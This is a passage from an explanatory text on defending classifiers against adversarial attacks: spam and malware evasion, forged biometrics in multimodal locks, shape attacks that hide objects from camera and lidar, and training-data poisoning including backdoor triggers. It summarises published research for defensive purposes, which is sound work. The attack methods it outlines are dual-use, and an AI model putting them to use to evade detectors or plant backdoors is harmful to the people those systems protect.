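The drawback of capping weights is that the classifier has to use many features, some of them redundant. A filter with a few large weights is easier to store and inspect, but also easier to evade. Sec-SVM also fails if the attacker makes enough changes. In a mimicry attack, the attacker adds features that are common in harmless apps and removes those that are rare in them. After many such changes, the feature lists of malware and harmless apps look almost the same, and no classifier that uses only those lists can separate them.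 The remedy is then to choose features that are harder to change.

### Why fewer features can help the attacker

Designers often discard features to save computing time or to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Suppose the five suspicious words in the earlier example nearly always occur together in the training spam. One of them sorts the training mail almost as well as all five, so an ordinary selection method may keep only that one. The filter loses almost no accuracy, but the spammer now has to disguise only one word instead of three.

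Zhang and colleagues built the attacker into the selection step. They look for the set of m features that maximises G + λS. G is accuracy without an attack, S is hardness of evasion, and λ sets how much S counts. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they build one up by forward selection:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature to the set in turn, on trial, and train a classifier on the result. Use cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing.
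3. On the held-back data, measure the accuracy G, then attack the malicious examples to estimate S.
4. Divide λ by the largest S among all the candidates, so that S counts on the same scale in each round.
5. Keep the feature that gave the highest G + λS, and go back to step 2 until the set has m features.

Backward elimination starts from the full set. In each round it drops the feature whose removal leaves the highest G + λS.

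Estimating S requires finding, for each malicious input x, the nearest input that evades detection. For a linear score g with weights w and the l2 distance, the nearest point on the boundary is x′ = x − g(x) · w/‖w‖². For curved boundaries, Zhang and colleagues run gradient descent from both x and the nearest legitimate example, then keep whichever result is closer to x. They use the second starting point because a search from x can get stuck where the score is flat. When features can only be present or absent, the search changes the ones with the largest gradients, one at a time.

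This takes a lot of computation. Choosing 100 words out of 500 by forward selection means trying 45,050 candidate sets, or about 225,000 training runs with five-fold cross-validation, each followed by a round of attacks. The designer has to do this only once, before the filter goes into use.

Zhang and colleagues tested forward selection on TREC 2007 spam, using 500 words and a linear SVM. In each of five repetitions, they trained on 2,500 emails and tested on another 2,500. They set λ to 0.5, accepting a loss of at most one percentage point in detection when there was no attack. The attacker could change up to 20 words, and either knew the filter completely or had only a substitute trained on 500 emails.

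Without an attack, the new method and ordinary forward selection did about equally well. Under attack, the new method was significantly better against both attackers at all four plotted set sizes, from 100 to 400 words. But even the attacker with only a substitute could still get past the filter almost every time by changing 20 words, if they knew which words it used.

The second test used 5,993 malicious and 5,591 legitimate PDF files. Each feature was the number of times one of 114 keywords appeared. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. Zhang and colleagues used backward elimination and an SVM with a curved boundary. The new method again did better in most cases, but results varied widely between repetitions. Few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker with full knowledge. Against an attacker with a substitute, the gains were significant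 for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features once the attacker could add more than about three keywords.

In the PDF test, the method mainly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower the counts of those keywords, and has fewer keywords to add that would make a malicious file look legitimate.

### The dispute over Lasso

In *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) came to the opposite conclusion, that using fewer features makes a classifier more secure. The studies they disputed include one by Zhang and colleagues, which was published in a journal in 2016 and posted online in 2020. Bao and colleagues used Lasso, a training method that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, so training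 also selects the features.

Bao and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers on images of handwritten 7s and 9s, on ransomware and on PDF malware, and looked for the smallest change that would fool each one. On the digits, the l1 distance needed was three times as large with all 784 pixels as with 10, which agrees with the earlier studies. But they argue that changing three features out of ten is a much bigger distortion than changing nine out of 784, and easier to detect. They therefore divided each l1 distance by the number of features, and each l2 distance by the square root of that number. The l-infinity distance needs no adjustment.

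On this measure, the 10-pixel classifier was 4 times as hard to fool as the full one under l1, 7 times under l2 and 10 times under l-infinity. The l1 figure is inconsistent with the threefold difference in raw distance, which the division should have turned into a factor of about 26 in the other direction. The smaller classifier was also about 4.5% less accurate. Bao and colleagues did find that manipulated inputs differed more from normal ones, statistically, when the classifier used fewer features.

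Much of the dispute is about how to measure an attacker's effort. A spammer's effort depends on how many words must be changed, not on what fraction of the filter's vocabulary they represent. To beat the five-word filter with equal weights, a spammer must change three of the five words, a relative distance of 0.6. A filter that uses only one of the words can be beaten by changing that word, a relative distance of 1. Dividing by the number of features therefore ranks the one-word filter as safer, although it is much easier to beat.

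Bao and colleagues have a good case for Lasso when an attacker can shift every pixel a little, because the effect of an l-infinity attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which Lasso penalises. Under an l1 budget, the effect depends on the largest weight, which Sec-SVM limits. A designer considering either defence should therefore first ask which budget the attacker faces.

### Attackers who substitute equivalent features

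Counting changed words can also overestimate the attacker's effort. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) studies attackers who replace a feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer can write "cash" for "money", or "claerance" for "clearance", and the reader still gets the message. Li and Vorobeychik group interchangeable features into equivalence classes and treat swaps within a class as easier for the attacker. Dropping features from the filter makes these swaps easier, because the filter then ignores more of the possible substitutes.

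In one study, researchers trained four kinds of classifier on Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, and simulated an attacker with limits on both cost and queries. Without an attacker, the error was usually lowest at a moderate number of words, but with one, the lowest error shifted towards more words. The error could rise further when the attacker substituted equivalent words, especially when the groups of equivalent words were large.

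Their simpler remedy is to give the classifier one feature per equivalence class, recording whether any member is present. Swapping "money" for "cash" then leaves the feature unchanged. This method often did better on the Enron data than two methods designed for classification under attack, but it did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam data.

Li and Vorobeychik's second remedy treats training as a game in which the designer picks a linear classifier and each attacker responds with the easiest evasion they can find. The designer minimises the error after those responses, plus a Lasso penalty that favours fewer features. To keep the problem solvable, Li and Vorobeychik grouped the attackers into 100 clusters and added possible attacks a few at a time. This method beat the alternatives on all three of their data sets. When they allowed the attacker more queries, the resulting classifiers used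 more features.

### Newer tests

The spam experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested small word-list filters on emails from 2007 or earlier and simulated attacks by editing lists of features instead of writing working spam messages. Capped weights have lasted longer. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) still list Sec-SVM, which caps its weights, among the notable Android detectors, and identify it as the source of the common practice of keeping 10,000 strings.

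Recent work gives more attention to how hard each feature is to change. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) computed the exact minimum cost of evasion for websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords, using a public set of 11,055 sites with 30 features. They assigned a cost of 1 or 2 units to changes to the page itself, because an attacker can make them within a day or so, and 4 or 8 units to changes to things like the age of the domain. They tested logistic regression and three ensembles of decision trees, all very accurate on unaltered sites.

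The median cost of evasion was 2 for all four models, so by this measure the ensembles were no harder to evade than the single linear model. More than 80% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions were to three features, all low-cost to change. Cutting the set to eight features, most of them high-cost to change, did not raise the median, because one of the eight was the site's security certificate, which an attacker can get for free. Using only seven page features lowered the median to 1.

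Allagan and colleagues also prove that if at least half of the detected sites can evade detection with a single change of the lowest cost, the median cost can't be higher than that. This follows almost directly from the definitions. It does not show that every classifier has this weakness, and they did not test one designed to resist evasion, such as Sec-SVM.

In Windows malware detection, a small set of features chosen with attackers in mind can be much safer than a large one. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compares the large EMBER feature set with a hand-picked one, using eight attacks on 200 pieces of malware that each model had caught. With EMBER, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a file by its most similar training examples, missed all 200 after the attacks. With the hand-picked features, it still caught 93.5%. A random forest, an ensemble of decision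 trees, caught 98.5% with the same features, but it scored 94.6% at separating malware from harmless files on ordinary data, and the larger set generally improves detection when no one is attacking.

Adversarial training is an alternative that does not change the features. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware evasion, counts it among the few defences that have consistently held up in tests.

Herzog and colleagues try to stop added features from helping the attacker at all. In a linear model, every harmless-looking string with a negative weight cancels some of the evidence against the app. Spreading the weights evenly forces the attacker to add more strings, but the attacker can still evade detection by adding enough of them. The five-word filter has no negative weights, so adding words to the email can never lower its score. Classifiers with this property are called monotone. Earlier monotone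 malware detectors lost accuracy because nothing could count in an app's favour, and one study reported a loss of about 13% in detection.

Herzog and colleagues' detector, MalSets, converts each string in an app into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, it keeps only the largest value found in any string. The last stage turns these maxima into a score that never falls when one of them rises. Adding strings cannot lower the maxima, so it can never make an app look safer. Because MalSets computes these numbers from the text of each string, it can also use strings that were not in its training data. In their data set of 224,965 apps, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not appeared in the training year.

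Herzog and colleagues tested MalSets against working apps into which attackers had transplanted code from harmless ones. None of the five families of attack, including white-box ones, got a malicious app past MalSets, and it had the best overall detection score under attack of the detectors they compared. Its guarantee covers only added features. They left out attacks that remove or disguise features, and in a spam filter, disguising a word is as easy as adding one.

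## Combining measurements of different kinds

The spam filters and malware detectors described so far take all their features from one source, such as the words of an email or the strings in an app, so an attacker who can edit that source can manipulate every feature. A designer can instead combine sources that an attacker would have to manipulate in different ways. For example, a door lock can check both a face and a fingerprint, and a self-driving car can combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A malware detector can combine static analysis, which inspects a program's file without running it, with dynamic analysis, which records what the program does when it runs. Adding unused strings to the file changes the static features but not the program's behaviour.

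The usual argument for such systems, that an attacker has to falsify every channel at once, holds only if no single channel can decide the outcome. Suppose the final score is a sum of one contribution per channel, and the attacker fully controls one of them. The system still rejects the attacker if the largest possible contribution from that channel, plus what the attacker's real data contribute in the others, stays below the threshold. Otherwise, it has the same weakness as a spam filter with one dominant weight. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, add a second objection, that every extra channel gives an intruder more points to attack.

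### Two traits and two fusion rules

A biometric matcher compares a presented trait, such as a fingerprint, with the stored one and returns a similarity score. A fusion rule combines the scores of several matchers into one decision. The system can err by rejecting a genuine user or by accepting an impostor.

A lock might score a face and a fingerprint from 0 to 1, with genuine users averaging 0.8 on each trait and impostors 0.3. The scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two traits vary independently. A sum rule accepts anyone whose scores add up to at least 1.1. A stricter rule requires at least 0.55 on each trait.

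An impostor with a forged face that scores 0.95 and their own fingerprint that scores 0.25 has a total of 1.2. A genuine user with a cut finger might score 0.85 for face and 0.5 for fingerprint, a total of 1.35. The sum rule accepts both people, and the strict rule rejects both.

| | Sum of at least 1.1 | At least 0.55 on both |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users rejected | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Impostors accepted, no forgery | 0.02% | 0.004% |
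| Impostors accepted, one perfect forgery | 50% | 0.6% |

A perfect forgery here scores like the real trait, averaging 0.8. The impostor's own trait averages 0.3, so the sum averages 1.1, which is exactly the threshold, and half of these impostors get in. At a higher threshold of 1.28, the sum rule rejects as many genuine users as the strict rule does but still admits about 10% of the forgers. To keep out nearly everyone with a forged score of 1.0, the threshold would have to be about 1.5, and the lock would then reject 24% of its genuine users.

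In malware detection, the strict rule blocks a program if either analysis flags it. This again causes more mistakes on harmless inputs. If each analysis wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs, independently of the other, the combination wrongly flags about 2%.

The strict rule loses much of its advantage when one trait is noisy. Suppose genuine fingerprint scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1. To reject no more than about 2% of genuine users, a common threshold has to fall to 0.39, which lets in an impostor with one perfect forgery 18% of the time. Giving the face its own threshold of 0.5 cuts this to about 2% when the fingerprint is forged, but a forged face still works 18% of the time because the fingerprint threshold has to stay low.

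### Allowing for forgers in the rule

Many biometric systems use a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the observed scores for a genuine user by their probability for an impostor. If the designer knows both distributions exactly, no other rule rejects fewer genuine users at the same false acceptance rate.

In the example above, each trait with score s adds 50(s − 0.55) to the logarithm of the ratio, so the likelihood-ratio rule is the same as the sum rule. A forged face scoring 0.8 multiplies the ratio by about 270,000, because ordinary impostors almost never score that high. The impostor's own fingerprint, at 0.3, divides it by the same number, which leaves a ratio of 1. The rule is optimal against impostors who don't forge anything, but its model doesn't account for forgery.

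Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, proposed two rules that take forgery into account, an extended likelihood ratio and one based on fuzzy logic. Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009), in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, give the details of the extended ratio. They assume that 1% of impostors attempt a forgery, of the face, the fingerprint or both with equal probability. An attempt fails 30% of the time for a face and 70% for a fingerprint, and a successful forgery scores like the real trait. The impostor distribution then becomes a mixture of four cases:

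- no successful forgery, with weight 0.9940
- only the face forged, with weight 0.0040
- only the fingerprint forged, with weight 0.0013
- both forged, with weight 0.0007

With these small weights, the ratio for the forged face at 0.8 and the real fingerprint at 0.3 falls from 1 to about 0.001, because a forger now explains that pair much better than a genuine user does. A genuine user who scores 0.8 on both traits still has a ratio of about 1,400.

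Ling and colleagues tested the rule on 100 artificial users, made by pairing face images from one database with fingerprints from another. They trained on 40 users, tested on 60 and repeated this ten times. To simulate a forged face, they combined a genuine face image with an impostor's fingerprint. With thresholds that accepted 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the usual likelihood ratio accepted 43% of these attempts, the fuzzy rule 4.7% and the extended ratio 4.3%.

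### Tests with simulated and real forgeries

A 2014 study by Biggio and colleagues tested how forging either a face or a fingerprint affects a system that checks both. They combined real face and fingerprint scores from 517 people using the usual likelihood ratio, set to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. An impostor with a perfect copy of the face got in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint got in about 70% of the time. The rule relied more on the fingerprint matcher because it separated people better.

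Perfect copies are a worst case. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, simulated weaker forgeries on the same 517 people. They moved the mean and spread of the forged scores only part of the way from an impostor's to a genuine user's. In one system, set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors, a shift of just over 15% in the fingerprint scores let in more than half of the forgers. These results come from simulations that assumed all the scores were normally distributed.

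*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) also models forgeries of varying quality, but its findings are more favourable to combination. It reports that combined systems are generally, though not always, more robust than single matchers.

Real forgeries were less convincing than the worst case. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012) tested them in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, and Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) built a model from the results in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*. The model treats a forged score as a random mixture of a genuine score and an impostor's score. Depending on the material, between 0.3% and 36% of fake fingerprints scored closer to the genuine score than to the impostor's. For faces, photographs taken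 with the person's cooperation did so at least 90% of the time, while personal photos and masks almost never did.

They then tested ten fusion rules on newer sets of fake fingerprints and faces that they had not used to build the model. They again paired faces and fingerprints at random and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table gives the share of attempts that six of the rules accepted when each rejected 2% of genuine users.

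| Fusion rule | No forgery | Forged fingerprint | Forged face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Minimum (both must pass) | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| SVM trained on simulated forgeries | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The minimum rule did worst against forged fingerprints, although it seems to force an attacker to forge both traits. It applies one threshold to both matchers, and that threshold has to be low for 98% of genuine users to pass both. At that threshold, it accepted even 3.8% of impostors who forged nothing. A mediocre forgery can also pass a low threshold, whereas with a sum or product its low score still lowers the combined score.

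The extended likelihood ratio accepted more forged fingerprints than the ordinary one, the opposite of what Ling and colleagues would predict. Biggio and colleagues argue that rules designed for perfect forgeries can do worse against real ones, which usually score somewhere between an impostor and a genuine user. They also gave the extended rule different attack probabilities. The two rules' acceptance rates varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 22 to 28 percentage points, so it is uncertain which rule accepts more forgeries. It is much clearer that one forged trait was often enough to fool the system, since even the best rule accepted about one forged fingerprint in six.

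### One object that misleads two sensors

Self-driving cars face a similar problem, except that the attacker wants the car to miss something. If the camera misses an obstacle, the lidar should still detect it. Stickers and paint change an object's colour but barely affect lidar measurements. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on lidar using lasers, but nobody had studied how those lasers affect camera-based recognition. An attacker who combined the two methods would also have to synchronise them.

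Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both sensors through a single property, the object's shape. Changing the shape changes both the pixels in the camera image and the positions of the points that the lidar records. Their white-box attack started from digital models of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, and used optimisation to alter the shape until the combined system no longer detected the object.

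They tested three types of object, each in 100 recorded driving scenes, against the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. The altered objects escaped detection more than 91% of the time. Objects made for one fusion algorithm also escaped detection by others about 75% of the time, an example of transfer. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

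The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an object and drove past it with a real lidar, which failed to detect it in 107 of 108 frames. They tested camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where both failed to detect the object at 85–90% of 20 randomly chosen positions. The attack targeted only these two kinds of sensor, so a car might still brake because of its radar, although Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the emergency brakes of popular cars failed to prevent 60% of crashes.

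### When separate sources are not independent

Camera and lidar work on different physical principles, but both respond to shape, so one change in an object's shape can cause errors in both. If an attacker makes every sensor wrong at once, the fusion rule cannot correct the error. A designer would need another source of measurements that the same change does not affect.

The fusion step can also create a dependence that the sensors themselves don't have. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches the results. A typical rule projects the lidar's box around an object onto the camera image and accepts a match if the overlap of the two boxes, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold. An attacker can target this rule, for instance by making false lidar data agree with the camera image. The system then treats the agreement as confirmation even though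 one sensor's data is false.

In early fusion, one neural network receives the data or features from all the sensors together. As with an averaged ensemble, a white-box attacker can follow its gradient through every channel. Training also doesn't necessarily make the network use every channel. Suppose two channels always have the same value x in the training data, and the score is w₁x + w₂x. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) give identical scores on every training example, but with (2, 0) an attacker needs to change only the first channel. Accuracy on ordinary data can't show which weights the network has learned. A designer can check whether it relies on a single channel by falsifying one channel at a time and seeing whether the decision changes, as the biometric tests did.

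Research on these weaknesses is still limited. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies, published from 2019 to 2025, of attacks on how self-driving cars perceive their surroundings. Most dealt with a single sensor, and only a few with the fusion step. Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack on camera and lidar, which made the system detect, with high confidence, objects that weren't there. They did not test the attack on a real car, and they name the lack of real-world testing as a gap in the field.

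## Limiting the effect of outliers in the training data

One outlier in the training data can move a filter's boundary far enough to let spam through. Suppose a filter only counts bad words and puts its boundary halfway between the average spam email and the average legitimate one. If it trains on ten spam emails with seven bad words each and nine legitimate emails with one each, the boundary is at 4. Adding the pharmacist's stock list from the first section, a legitimate email with 50 bad words, raises the legitimate average from 1 to 5.9 and moves the boundary to 6.45, so spam with five or six bad words gets through. A wrong label on an ordinary email does less harm here. If the tenth legitimate email were really spam with seven bad words, the boundary would move only to 4.3.

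### Training members on different samples

The standard way to limit such a point's effect is bagging, the resampling method from the earlier spam filter tests. Breiman (1996) introduced it in *Bagging Predictors*. Each ensemble member trains on a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the training set and drawn from it at random with replacement. The members average their outputs to predict a number and vote to predict a label. A variant called subbagging draws smaller samples without replacement.

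Suppose each member of the spam filter trains on all the spam but only four of the ten legitimate emails. The 40% of members whose sample includes the stock list have a boundary of about 10.1, and the other 60% have a boundary of 4. Averaging the boundaries gives 6.45 again, which is no improvement. But if the members vote on an email with five bad words, 60% classify it as spam and the ensemble blocks it. Taking the median of the boundaries, which is 4, has the same effect.

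Voting works here because only a minority of members are affected. If each member instead drew ten legitimate emails with replacement, about 65% would get the stock list at least once, and the spam would get through.

Each draw from n training examples misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so a bootstrap sample of n draws misses it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% unless n is very small. The example therefore appears in about 63% of such samples, and most ensemble members train on it. A subsample that contains a fraction p of the data misses k given outliers with probability about (1 − p)ᵏ. For ten outliers and 1% subsamples, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so only about 10% of the members train on any of the outliers.

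| Sample for each member | 1 outlier | 2 outliers | 10 outliers | 100 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size bootstrap | 63% | 86% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 50% subsample | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% subsample | 10% | 19% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1% subsample | 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The table shows the share of members whose sample contains at least one outlier. To keep that share below half, the fraction p has to be less than about 0.69/k, where k is the number of outliers. That is 7% for ten outliers and 0.7% for a hundred. The limit depends on the number of outliers, not on their share of the data, so this protection is much more practical with a large training set, where a small sample can still contain many examples. A 7% sample of a million examples has 70,000.

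*Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) shows that, when predictions lie between 0 and 1, removing one training point changes a bagged prediction by at most p, the fraction of the resampled training sets that contain the point. This holds for any learning method, because removing the point affects only the ensemble members trained on it, and each of their predictions can change by at most 1. The limit cannot be improved in general, since a method that outputs 1 for any input in its training data and 0 otherwise reaches it.

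Most training points have much less effect. For subbagging with very many members, Soloff and colleagues prove that the share δ of training points that can each move a given prediction by more than ε is at most

p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)ε²)

With 500 examples and each member trained on a random half of them, at most 25 examples can move the ensemble's prediction by more than 0.1. That protects well against an accident at a random point, but it does little to limit the effect of the few most influential points, which are the kind an attacker would try to plant. These limits also assume bounded outputs. For models with unbounded outputs, Soloff and colleagues suggest clipping each member's prediction to the range of outcomes in the training data, excluding a few of the most extreme.

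### Bagging as a way to equalise influence

Grandvalet (2004), in *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, argued that bagging mainly evens out the influence of training points, and that it reduces variance only if the points that lose influence were harmful. The usual explanation is that bagging reduces variance by averaging.

A training point's influence can be measured by its leverage, which is how far the model's prediction at that point moves when the point's own value moves by one unit. In one experiment, a smooth curve was fitted to data with an isolated point at the edge. The point had a leverage of 0.97, so the curve passed close to it whatever its value. Another 1,000 curves were then fitted to bootstrap samples. The point was absent from about 37% of the samples and had no influence on those curves. In the rest its leverage was about 0.97, however many copies the sample contained. Bagging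 therefore cut its influence to about 63% of what it had been. Two outliers side by side kept 86% of their joint influence, because a bootstrap sample rarely misses both.

To check that bagging's effect came from leaving points out of some samples, Grandvalet changed the samples in two ways. Giving every left-out point a small weight, on average less than a tenth of a normal one, removed most of the effect. Counting repeated copies only once hardly changed the result. Drawing 63% of the data without replacement also worked about as well as the bootstrap.

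Equalising influence can also do harm. Grandvalet estimated the centre of 20 numbers, some of which came from a distribution ten times wider than the rest. The median puts all its weight on the two middle numbers, and bagging spreads some of that weight to their neighbours. When an average of 5% of the numbers came from the wide distribution, bagging lowered the median's variance from 0.077 to 0.068. At 70%, it raised the variance from 1.12 to 1.54 because the neighbours were often outliers too. He recommends standard robust statistics for linear models and sees bagging as more useful for non-linear ones, where finding the influential points takes a lot of computation.

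### Boosting and mislabelled examples

Boosting trains the members of an ensemble one after another, with more emphasis each time on the examples that earlier members got wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known version, weights every example and adjusts the weights after each round so that the examples the latest member got wrong hold half of the total weight. If the first member gets 10 of 100 equally weighted examples wrong, each of those 10 then has a weight of 0.05, and each of the other 90 has about 0.0056. This helps the ensemble learn hard cases, but if an example is hard only because its label is wrong, the extra weight pushes the next member to fit the wrong label.

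*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared up to 100 boosted trees with 200 bagged ones on 33 tasks. On the original data, boosting was significantly better than bagging on eight tasks and worse on one. Dietterich then mislabelled a randomly chosen share of the examples in nine tasks. The table shows wins, losses and ties for the method named first.

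| Wrong labels | Bagging against a single tree | AdaBoost against a single tree | Bagging against AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4–0–5 | 6–0–3 | 0–5–4 |
| 5% | 6–0–3 | 3–3–3 | 5–1–3 |
| 10% | 5–0–4 | 2–3–4 | 6–1–2 |
| 20% | 7–0–2 | 3–6–0 | 6–0–3 |

Mislabelling 5% of the examples was enough to reverse the ranking. In one data set with 20% wrong labels, AdaBoost soon put half the weight on the mislabelled examples. The exact counts are less reliable than the trend, because the methods had already differed on the nine tasks and the statistical test Dietterich used finds differences somewhat too often.

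When a fifth of all labels are wrong, about a fifth of the labels in each subsample are wrong too, so subsampling cannot keep most members from training on wrong labels. Dietterich suggests that bagging still works because each bootstrap sample leaves out a different third or so of the mislabelled examples, so the members make different mistakes and the vote cancels many of them. He measured diversity by κ, the agreement between two members beyond what chance would produce, and found that wrong labels made bagged trees agree less, but he did not test the explanation itself.

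Some variants of boosting limit the weight that a single example can gain. AdaBoost's penalty grows exponentially, so an example with a score of 3 on the wrong side of the boundary has 20 times the influence of one on the boundary. LogitBoost uses a logistic penalty, which limits this ratio to 2. BrownBoost goes further and stops fitting examples that successive members misclassify.

### What random features add

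A random forest is a bagged ensemble of decision trees in which each split must be chosen from a random subset of the features. This makes the trees less alike, which lowers the correlation in the variance formula given earlier.

Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, prove that choosing features at random also reduces feature instability, which they define as the average squared change in a prediction after removing one feature and retraining. Instance instability is the same measure for removing one training example. Their proofs cover a linear model and random forests, and the guarantees are stronger for smaller subsets of features. In their random forest experiments, feature instability helped to explain the gap between training and test error even after they had accounted for instance instability.

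Random features protect mainly against faulty or missing measurements. They do not keep mislabelled examples out of any tree's training data. Dietterich tested a method that trained every tree on all the data but picked each split at random from the 20 best. Without added noise, it beat bagging on three of nine tasks, lost on three and tied on three. With 10% wrong labels, it won on one and lost on six. A random forest avoids this weakness because its trees also train on different samples.

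### Planted training points

Spam filters have to keep learning from new mail because spammers keep changing their methods, so an attacker can get examples into the training data by sending emails. The attacker does not need to control the labels, because spam padded with everyday words and correctly labelled as spam can teach the filter to block ordinary mail that uses those words.

In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) argued that planted points are a kind of outlier and that bagging should therefore weaken them. Earlier work had found that bagging limits the effect of outliers best when the most outlying examples are less likely to enter each sample. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on a system that detects attacks on websites, and concluded from what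 they called preliminary results that it could be a very promising defence.

The analogy with outliers is weaker when an attacker can plant many similar points. Grandvalet's pair of neighbouring outliers kept most of its influence, and at least one of a group of five would appear in over 99% of full-size bootstrap samples. If an attacker plants 200 emails in a training set of 20,000, each member could train on only about 69 emails for most members to avoid all the planted ones. This is a worst-case count, since a member trained on one or two planted emails may still classify correctly. Splitting the training data into separate parts, one per member, would limit each planted point to a single member and make robustness easier to prove.

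*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) combines small samples of the training data with deliberate noise to defend against attackers who plant examples containing a hidden trigger, so that the model mislabels any input with that trigger. A designer can use very small samples in the hope of leaving out the planted examples, or keep more data and add random noise to drown out the manipulation. In the experiments, randomly changing labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. In one of these, on handwritten digits, strong noise in both images and labels gave guarantees against the poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set.

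### When bagging makes predictions less stable

In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) tested how often a classifier changes its answers when its training data change. They removed or resampled examples but did not insert manipulated ones or alter labels, so their results apply more to accidental changes in the data than to attacks. The main task was to classify causes of death into five categories from interviews with relatives. They used 6,115 cases for training and 1,726 for testing, and built ensembles of 500 members, each trained on half the data.

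Ensembling made unstable classifiers much more stable but made stable ones slightly less so. When Edelhertz and colleagues removed one example and retrained, a single decision tree changed 0.2% of its answers on average, and the ensemble changed 1.3%. When they resampled the whole training set, the single tree changed 31.7% and the ensemble 12.5%.

The ensemble's extra instability comes from the random choice of samples, since it appeared even when the researchers redrew the samples without changing the data. The label of a case near the boundary can change with such small differences. Increasing the ensemble from 500 to 2,500 members did not help the worst case, whose label still changed in about 98% of the reruns. A rule that returns two labels when their probabilities are close removed nearly all of this instability, but it is useful only where someone can act on two labels.

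### The cost of small samples

Members that train on smaller samples learn less, and voting does not make up for this if they all lack the same knowledge. Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 emails in a training set belong to a rare but genuine type of spam. About 82% of the members that train on 1% samples never see one, so the vote will probably miss that type. Small samples protect the ensemble from ten outliers, but they also keep out rare examples that it should learn from. Even the pharmacist's stock list was a legitimate email, and a filter that ignores it will block the next one like it.

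Edelhertz and colleagues found that samples do not always need to be small. For a neural network, instability was about as low when each ensemble member trained on 95% of the data as when it trained on 50%. But they tested the removal of single examples, and a 95% sample offers almost no protection against a group of outliers.

They also tried an ensemble without weakened members. It combines the votes of thousands of different decision trees that all fit the full training set almost equally well. On data about home loans, this lowered the average share of changed answers from 4.1% to 0.5%, the same as subbagging. On an artificial data set, chosen because it has many such trees, it lowered the share from 27.5% to 8.0%, while subbagging lowered it to 3.3%. The trees are not guaranteed to disagree, and at present the method is practical for few kinds of model besides small decision trees.

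## Using disagreement between models to flag unusual inputs

The ensembles described so far nearly always give a label, however odd the input. An ensemble can also abstain, by giving no label and passing the input to a person or a slower test. Edelhertz and colleagues' rule of returning two labels when their probabilities are close is a mild version of this. Disagreement among an ensemble's members can indicate that it is likely to be wrong and should abstain. Because training barely constrains the scores far from the training examples, members with different starting weights, samples or features tend to give different answers there.

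### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is the vote split, the share of members that choose each label. Entropy also takes their confidence into account, because it measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

With two labels, the entropy is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split. For an ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction divides exactly into two parts:

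H(average prediction) = average of the members' entropies + disagreement

The disagreement term is also called mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. Researchers often call the members' average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the data. They often call the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.

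The table applies these measures to three spam filters in four situations. The third row uses the probabilities from the earlier example.

| Situation | Probabilities of spam | Votes for spam | Entropy of the average | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 3 of 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
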